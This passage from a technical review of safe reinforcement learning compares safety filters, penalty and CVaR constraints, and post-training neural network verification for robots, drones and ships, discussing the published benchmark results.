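Lowering the proposal from 30 to 29 does not change the executed rate, so ∇_a ψ is zero and the policy again stays the same. The gradient here is exactly zero, but a real critic is only approximately flat, and its errors can leave a slope for the policy to follow. The researchers think this is why TD3 had trouble converging only when the filter was part of the policy.

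The distinction makes no difference for some algorithms. A2C, whose policy samples actions at random and whose critic rates states instead of actions, makes identical updates in both cases. Random sampling also helps generally, because some proposed actions fall inside the verified range, where different actions bring different returns.

The usual remedy is the squared-distance penalty that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used for their drone. With a weight of w, the penalty is 400w for proposing 30 and 361w for proposing 29, so training pushes the policy to lower its proposal. When the filter is part of the policy, engineers can add the distance directly to the policy's loss. The penalty pulls an unsafe proposal to the boundary but no further. The paper's new alternative trains a second critic to predict all future penalties, which can move the proposal inside the boundary.

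With TD3, both remedies raised returns on all four test tasks when the filter was part of the policy. The second critic worked better for balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor and managing a building's energy use. The direct distance term worked better for navigation, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles and the best permitted action usually lies on the boundary. On every task, the better remedy at least matched a penalised agent that treated the filter as part of the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

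A penalty can also lower the return in navigation. With A2C, all the remedies did so slightly, even with the best of the four penalty weights the researchers tried. This is probably because a penalty for interventions discourages the agent from steering close to obstacles, which the shortest path requires. The paper reports returns and not goal-reaching rates, so it doesn't show whether any agent failed to reach the goal.

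Replacement also causes action aliasing. In a given state, every unsafe proposal leads to the same fallback command, or to a draw from the same set, so an accurate critic assigns all unsafe proposals the same value. Aliasing therefore can't be the whole explanation if projection does worse than replacement.

### The benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point despite small random disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane. For each task, all the filters used the same set of safe states, and the agents trained with their filters on. The team used TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions, and ran each combination with ten random seeds.

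No filtered agent broke a safety limit. The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor task than on the pendulum task. The table gives the mean reward over 30 test episodes (closer to zero is better), followed by the share of steps on which the filter changed the action. Agents in the penalty columns lost reward during training whenever the filter intervened, but the rewards shown exclude this penalty.

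| Algorithm | Random replacement | Random replacement, penalty | Projection | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, list | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |

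Averaged over the five rows, random replacement scored −0.18 and projection −0.24. With the penalty, the averages improved to −0.16 and −0.21. These averages agree with the team's conclusion that replacement did best on average and that a penalty helps. But projection did better than random replacement with continuous PPO without the penalty, and the penalty slightly lowered three of the ten scores. The standard deviations reach 0.16, so the smaller differences mean little.

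Compared with the other methods, masking scored best with TD3 (−0.16) and worst with DQN (−0.15). It scored −0.43 with continuous PPO and −0.25 with discrete PPO. The learning algorithm therefore mattered at least as much as the correction method.

Random replacement did better than the fallback controller with TD3, SAC and the list version of PPO, but worse with continuous PPO (−0.39 against −0.27). Ceusters and colleagues (2023), whom the team cites, found the fallback better in a study of energy systems. Whether a random action does less harm than a fallback presumably depends on how well the fallback serves the task's goal.

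PPO did much worse when the executed action was stored instead of the proposed one. With the list version and random replacement, its reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter intervened on 82% of steps instead of 2%. TD3 scored about the same either way (−0.18 and −0.19). This supports the earlier explanation for the failure of Hamilton and colleagues' docking agents.

Krasowski's team suggests that projection also has a physical disadvantage. It leaves the system at the edge of what the filter accepts, so few actions may be safe at the next step. Several unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost no safe actions.

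Neither task is navigation, so the ranking is limited evidence about goal-reaching. A balanced pendulum and a hovering quadrotor are already at their goals, which are safe states. An action that keeps the system well inside the safe region therefore also tends to keep it near its goal, so a random safe action does little harm to performance. A ship that makes a random safe turn, however, may end up further from its destination.

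Tests closer to navigation provide weak evidence in favour of projection. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking task, agents trained with the filter but without a penalty docked somewhat more often with projection than with replacement. The benchmark paper also mentions a driving study in which Wang (2022) found that the car reached its goal less often with masking than with projection. However, the masked car could choose from only three actions, which may have caused the difference.

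The benchmark includes no agent whose filter was added only after training, so it can't show which correction keeps the mismatch loss small. For such an agent, the correction must leave the policy able to reach the goal, and being easy to learn from doesn't help because training is already over.

### Choosing the replacement by predicted return

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* describes a filter that chooses its replacement with the goal in mind. It works on agents trained with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that stores a value Q(s, a) for every state and action and learns from both real steps and steps simulated in a model. The filter needs no retraining and works as follows:

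1. It checks whether the policy's next move, and its moves for N steps after that, are all safe. If so, the agent moves as the policy proposes.
2. If not, the filter copies the Q-values of all states that the agent could reach within N + 1 steps.
3. It simulates moves from randomly chosen nearby states, replaces any unsafe move as the filter would in reality, and updates the copied values with the results.
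4. The agent takes the move with the highest updated value, or occasionally a random one. A last check replaces the move if it is unsafe, so the guarantee stays hard.

The original Q-values don't change, so a temporary obstacle does not spoil what the agent has learned. An older method by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) has the agent rank several actions and carries out the highest-ranked safe one. That works only if the ranking is good, which is doubtful for a policy trained without the filter. The predictive filter recalculates the ranking for the current situation.

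The researchers trained an agent on small grids of 36 or 49 cells and changed the grid afterward. In the first test, new obstacles blocked the learned path. In the second, a gate on the path stayed closed until the third time step. For comparison, they used a filter that replaces unsafe moves with "stop" and an agent retrained on the changed grid. The table gives the average number of steps relative to the shortest safe path, followed by the computing time per step. Each average covers several starting cells.

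| Method | Blocked path | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with "stop" | never arrives | 1.00 (0.75 s) |
| Predictive filter, N = 0 | never arrives | 1.07 (0.86 s) |
| Predictive filter, N = 1 | 1.06 (1.15 s) | 1.06 (0.94 s) |
| Predictive filter, N = 2 | 1.05 (1.76 s) | 1.05 (0.97 s) |
| Retrained agent | 1.00 (0.72 s) | 1.35 (0.73 s) |

Without any filter, the agent collided in both tests. On the blocked path, the "stop" filter held the agent in front of the obstacle forever, and with N = 0 the agent looped. Looking one step further was enough to find a way around. Looking two steps further instead of one shortened the path by only about 1.5% but took 53% more computing time per step.

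Stopping was the best response at the gate because the gate soon opened. The researchers point out that if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later, walking around would be quicker, but the "stop" filter would still keep the agent waiting. The retrained agent did worst at the gate because it had learned to take the long way around.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a better correction can prevent a loss without retraining. The agent and the safety rule were the same in each filtered test, yet one correction left the agent stranded and another took it to the goal along an almost optimal path. The ship study's emergency controller, like "stop", ignores the goal, so a filter that chose among several verified manoeuvres by predicted progress might let more ships reach their goals. Nobody appears to have tried this on the ships.

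The grid results may not carry over to open water. The researchers argue that the updated values approach the best possible under the filter, but only if the model is complete, the prediction covers every reachable state and nothing in the surroundings moves. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, a worst-case forecast covers up to 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half of either grid. Continuous positions and speeds would also make the table of Q-values far too large. The researchers doubt that the tree search Banerjee and colleagues (2024) use to plan safe recoveries in continuous spaces would be fast enough for long horizons and complex vehicles.

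## Can a policy be trained with soft constraints and verified afterwards?

Engineers can train a policy with soft constraints and verify the finished network, but verification usually finds inputs on which the policy is unsafe. In the largest test, 778 of 780 policies failed at least one check, although each had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs. Offline verification itself leaves the goal-reaching rate unchanged. The loss in performance comes afterwards, when engineers reject the policy, retrain it or add a filter.

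### Penalties, average limits and tail limits

The simplest soft constraint is a penalty. Let r_t be the reward at step t, and let c_t be a cost that is 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

E[sum over t of γᵗ (r_t − w c_t)],

where the engineer chooses the weight w.

A constrained objective replaces the weight with a limit b on the expected cost:

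maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b.

Here J_R is the expected sum of rewards under policy π, and J_C is the expected sum of costs. Most algorithms solve this through its Lagrangian, which turns the limit back into a penalty:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − b).

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight, which training raises while the average cost is above b and lowers while the average cost is below b.

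An average can hide rare but very bad runs. Suppose robot A spends 2 steps too close to an obstacle in every episode, while robot B spends none in 92 of 100 episodes and 25 in each of the other eight. Both average 2 steps. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) distinguishes them because it is the average cost in the worst share 1 − α of episodes. With α = 0.9, robot A's CVaR is 2. Robot B's worst ten episodes contain 200 unsafe steps, so its CVaR is 20. The formal definition is

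CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / (1 − α) },

where C is the total cost of an episode. The best u is the value-at-risk, the cost that a share α of episodes does not exceed. For robot B it is 0, and the formula gives 0 + 2/0.1 = 20.

A CVaR limit is still a soft constraint, because a single episode can exceed it.

### The cost of soft constraints in goals reached

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated Turtlebot with several soft constraints and tested it in an unfamiliar arena. One of the penalties uses safety properties, rules such as "if an obstacle is close in front, do not go forward". When a property covers the robot's situation, the program samples similar situations and uses the share in which the network would choose the forbidden action, called the violation, as the penalty.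 With 100 samples, the estimate took about 0.05 seconds and was within 1% of the exact value, which took more than two and a half minutes to compute.

Writing such properties by hand requires knowing the dangers in advance. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) introduced CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties), which builds them during training instead. After each collision, CROP takes the robot's previous observation, puts a small interval around every value in it, and forbids the action that led to the crash whenever the values fall within those intervals. It merges similar properties and starts a new collection in each episode.

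The table gives the average number of goals reached and the average collision cost in each study's test arena. The two studies used different sensors, so figures are comparable only within a study.

| Training with PPO | Marchesini: goals | Marchesini: cost | Marzari: goals | Marzari: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10.0 | 52.0 | – | – |
| Penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
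| Penalty from hand-written properties | 7.7 | 17.9 | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Penalty from collected properties (CROP) | – | – | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Lagrangian limit on average cost | 2.5 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

In the first study, every soft constraint reduced the number of goals reached, by between 23% and 75%. Part of this loss comes from the test setup. The robot could drive through obstacles and carry on, so the unconstrained policy could reach goals by routes that the constraints discouraged.

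The Lagrangian policy lost far more goals than the policy with the property penalty, although their collision costs were almost equal, so greater safety does not explain the difference. Marzari and colleagues also found that the Lagrangian policy reached the fewest goals. They rule out longer but safer paths as the reason, because CROP had lower costs too. Both teams argue that constrained training restricts exploration.

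Marzari and colleagues then verified the finished networks against five hand-written properties and found that none of the methods eliminated violations. For policies trained among fixed obstacles, an average of 0.35% of inputs led to a forbidden action with CROP, 0.38% with hand-written properties, 0.44% with the Lagrangian limit and 0.52% with the collision penalty.

These shares also predicted collisions poorly. The policies trained on hand-written properties came close to CROP in verification but had 47 times its collision cost in the unfamiliar arena. A likely reason is that the five properties do not cover every way to crash. Marchesini and colleagues had also generated a new property from each collision, but the later study's version of their method used only the hand-written list. The CROP paper also converts its lower violation during training into as many as 11,740 "fewer collisions",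 but that number counts sampled inputs, not crashes.

### Selecting from 780 policies

If some trained policies pass verification, engineers can deploy one of those and discard the rest. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, tried this with 780 policies for a Turtlebot, 260 each trained with PPO, Reinforce (an older policy-gradient method) and DDQN (a variant of DQN). Each network receives seven laser readings, 30 degrees apart, plus the distance and direction of the goal. The robot can move forward, turn left or turn right.

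The verifier takes a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and either finds an input in the range that produces that output or proves that none exists. Three of the six checks test whether the robot can drive into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right while another direction is free. The other three test whether it can turn on the spot endlessly, either alternating between left and right or going round in full circles.

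A loop involves several decisions, so the verifier must know how one turn changes the next observation. Amir and colleagues simplified this by making the robot turn exactly the angle between neighbouring lasers. After a turn, each reading moves to the next laser and only one reading is new. The policies are deterministic, so a robot that returns to the same readings will repeat the same turns forever.

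Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one collision check, and 26 of the remaining 28 could enter a loop. That left two policies, both trained with PPO. The loop checks matter for goal-reaching because a robot that keeps turning on the spot never reaches its goal. The team also measured how far away an obstacle ahead must be before a policy will move forward. One of the two remaining policies needed twice the distance the other did, which can keep a robot from reaching a goal close to an obstacle.

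Selecting a policy that passes verification reduces goal-reaching only slightly. Every candidate had succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs, so choosing one that passed could lower the success rate by at most 4 percentage points in those conditions. The main drawback is the time needed to train and check the candidates. Although the networks had only two layers of 16 neurons, 9.6% of all checks reached the 12-hour limit.

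A search may also find no safe policy. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) report that none of the hundreds of policies they analysed was safe on every input.

A policy can succeed in 96% of runs and still fail a check, because one bad input is enough and the robot may never encounter it. However, Amir and colleagues reproduced some of these failures on a physical robot. The two policies that passed are not proven to reach the goal, because the collision checks cover only a single step and three positions of the obstacle, and the loop checks cover only turning on the spot.

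### What a safety rate measures

Engineers can measure the share of situations in which a policy is safe, instead of giving it a pass or fail. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for VIA, a method that trains a TD3 policy under a CVaR limit. The simulated robot crosses a 10 by 10 m arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle adds 1 to the episode's cost, and coming within 0.4 m counts as a collision and ends the episode. The "ten navigation scenarios" in the paper's summary are ten fixed pairs of start and goal.

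After training, the team computes the safety rate from the states that the robot visited in its test runs:

1. For each state, a program assumes that every input to the network could be wrong by up to 0.01. It calculates bounds on the speeds and turning rates that the network could then choose.
2. It takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which gives nine combinations.
3. It simulates each combination for one control interval. The state counts as safe if the robot stays more than 0.4 m from every obstacle in all nine simulations.
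4. The safety rate is the number of safe states divided by the number of states checked.

The table compares VIA with six other methods, which the team adapted to the same learning algorithm and network.

| Method | Constraint | Goal reached | Collisions | Average cost | Safety rate, all runs | Safety rate, runs ending in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | none | 76.7% | 15.0% | – | 98.4% | 85.2% |
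| TD7 | none | 78.0% | 12.0% | – | 95.1% | 84.7% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | average cost | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| RCPO | average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% | 88.1% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% | 87.2% |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% | 94.4% |

VIA, which was trained with a soft constraint, had a goal-reaching rate 21.6 percentage points higher than unconstrained TD3, probably because collisions end the episode in this test. VIA's rate rose from 86.0% to 98.3% when α was increased from 0.1 to 0.9, which applies the limit to a smaller tail of worse outcomes. However, the other two CVaR methods did no better than RCPO, which limits only the average. With five training seeds and ten routes, one run changes the rate by about 2 points, so VIA's lead over RCPO is roughly four runs.

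VIA also does not strictly enforce the CVaR limit. Its multiplier rises when the sum of the value-at-risk and the average cost exceeds b, and this sum can be far below the CVaR. For robot B in the earlier example, the sum is 2 and the CVaR is 20. With the paper's limit of b = 10, the multiplier would fall even though the CVaR is twice the limit. He and colleagues use the average because their network estimates costs less reliably when it learns from old data.

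Rankings by average cost and by safety rate differ because the cost depends on where the robot went, while the safety rate depends on where it might have gone with slightly different sensor readings. A robot that stays 0.45 m from an obstacle as it passes adds to its cost at every step, but its states count as safe if small sensor errors barely change its course. A robot that keeps just over 0.5 m away has no cost, but its states count as unsafe if a small error could make it swerve to within 0.4 m.

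He and colleagues point to RCPO, which had a lower average cost than VIA but also a lower safety rate. This is weak evidence, because the average costs differ by only 0.35 but vary by about 1.5 between training runs. A clearer problem is that unconstrained TD3 had a higher safety rate than RCPO even though it collided almost four times as often, so the safety rate can't replace the collision rate.

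A safety rate below 100% does not guarantee that any particular run is safe. Verification took 2.5 seconds per state and 3.8 minutes per run, so a run has about 90 states. A safety rate of 99.1% therefore leaves nearly one unsafe state per run on average. In VIA's runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states counted as safe, because a crash takes up only the last few steps of a long approach.

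Even a safety rate of 100% would not be a hard guarantee, because the calculation covers only states that the robot visited and tests nine actions for one interval at a time. He et al. describe it as a sampled test, not a proof that the moving robot stays safe. In their 500 runs on a physical robot, for example, the safety rate was 99.2%, practically the same as in simulation, but collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% and goal-reaching fell to 90.0%.

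### A filter only where verification fails

When no policy passes, engineers can use the verification results to decide where a filter is needed. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies to move a point to a goal past walls and obstacles. The best five reached the goal in 91% to 97% of runs, about 95% on average, and none collided in 100 trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. A hundred trials can easily miss rare failures, since a policy that crashes once in 250 runs has about a two-in-three chance of completing 100 without a crash. In a later comparison, the same policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%.

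A conventional filter eliminated these collisions, but checking every step made decisions 31 to 40 times slower, although the filter changed only 5% to 11% of actions. The team's remedy, verification-guided shielding, activates the filter only when the current input lies in a region identified offline as unsafe. To find these regions, a sampling program divides all possible inputs into regions and estimates which are safe. A formal verifier then checks the regions that look safe and reclassifies as unsafe any that contain a counterexample. This leaves about 60,000 unsafe regions per policy, so another program merges them into larger ones that the robot can look up quickly.

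The guided filter was active on 29% to 45% of steps and made decisions 13 to 22 times slower. In a second task with a wheeled robot, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. The team skipped the formal step in that task to save time, so those policies have only a probabilistic guarantee.

The results include collisions, interventions and computing time with the filter on, but no goal-reaching rates. In principle, the guided filter should have the same effect on goal-reaching as one that is always active. A filter that leaves safe actions alone would change nothing where the verifier has proved the policy safe, and both filters make the same corrections elsewhere. The method therefore saves computation but does not reduce the mismatch loss.

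A related method does have evidence on goal-reaching. The filter in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* raised every tested policy's success rate. The method starts from the collisions that occurred in training and searches around each one for regions of inputs where the finished policy would probably act unsafely. The filter then keeps the robot away from those regions and from obstacles it detects. The search may label some safe inputs as unsafe, which the researchers accept as the less dangerous error.

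### Whether soft constraints prepare a policy for a hard filter

Training a policy with a soft constraint can leave a hard filter little to correct. If the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, the goal-reaching rate can't fall by more than the share of runs in which the filter intervenes at least once. Engineers can estimate this share in advance by running the filter's check without letting it change any actions.

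That share can be large even when interventions are rare. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being blocked by the filter, about 60% of 90-step runs would contain at least one intervention. The policy may still recover from most interventions, as the penalised docking agents did, so the share is only an upper limit.

In the ship study, the soft constraint, a rule reward, hardly helped. With the filter on, the policy trained with the reward reached its goal 47.6% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the policy trained without it. The reward had reduced rule violations by only about 15%, so the filter still had many to correct.

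Krasowski and Althoff's reward function may explain why. Turning away from the other ship reduces the penalty even when the agent has right of way and the filter requires it to hold its course, so the reward can encourage a manoeuvre that the filter forbids. The reward also has no term for the minimum turn or its deadline.

The penalties worked better in the drone and docking studies, where they applied to the same limits that the filter enforced. These tasks also had simpler rules than the COLREGS, so the match between penalty and filter may not be the only reason.

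Penalties based on safety properties follow the same principle, since training discourages the behaviour that verification later checks for. Marchesini and colleagues name a hard filter as future work, but neither they, Marzari and colleagues, nor He and colleagues tested their policies with one. The seven methods in the study by He and colleagues would suit this experiment because they share a network design and a task. Adding the same hard filter to all seven would show whether the policies with the highest safety rates also have the smallest drop in goals reached.
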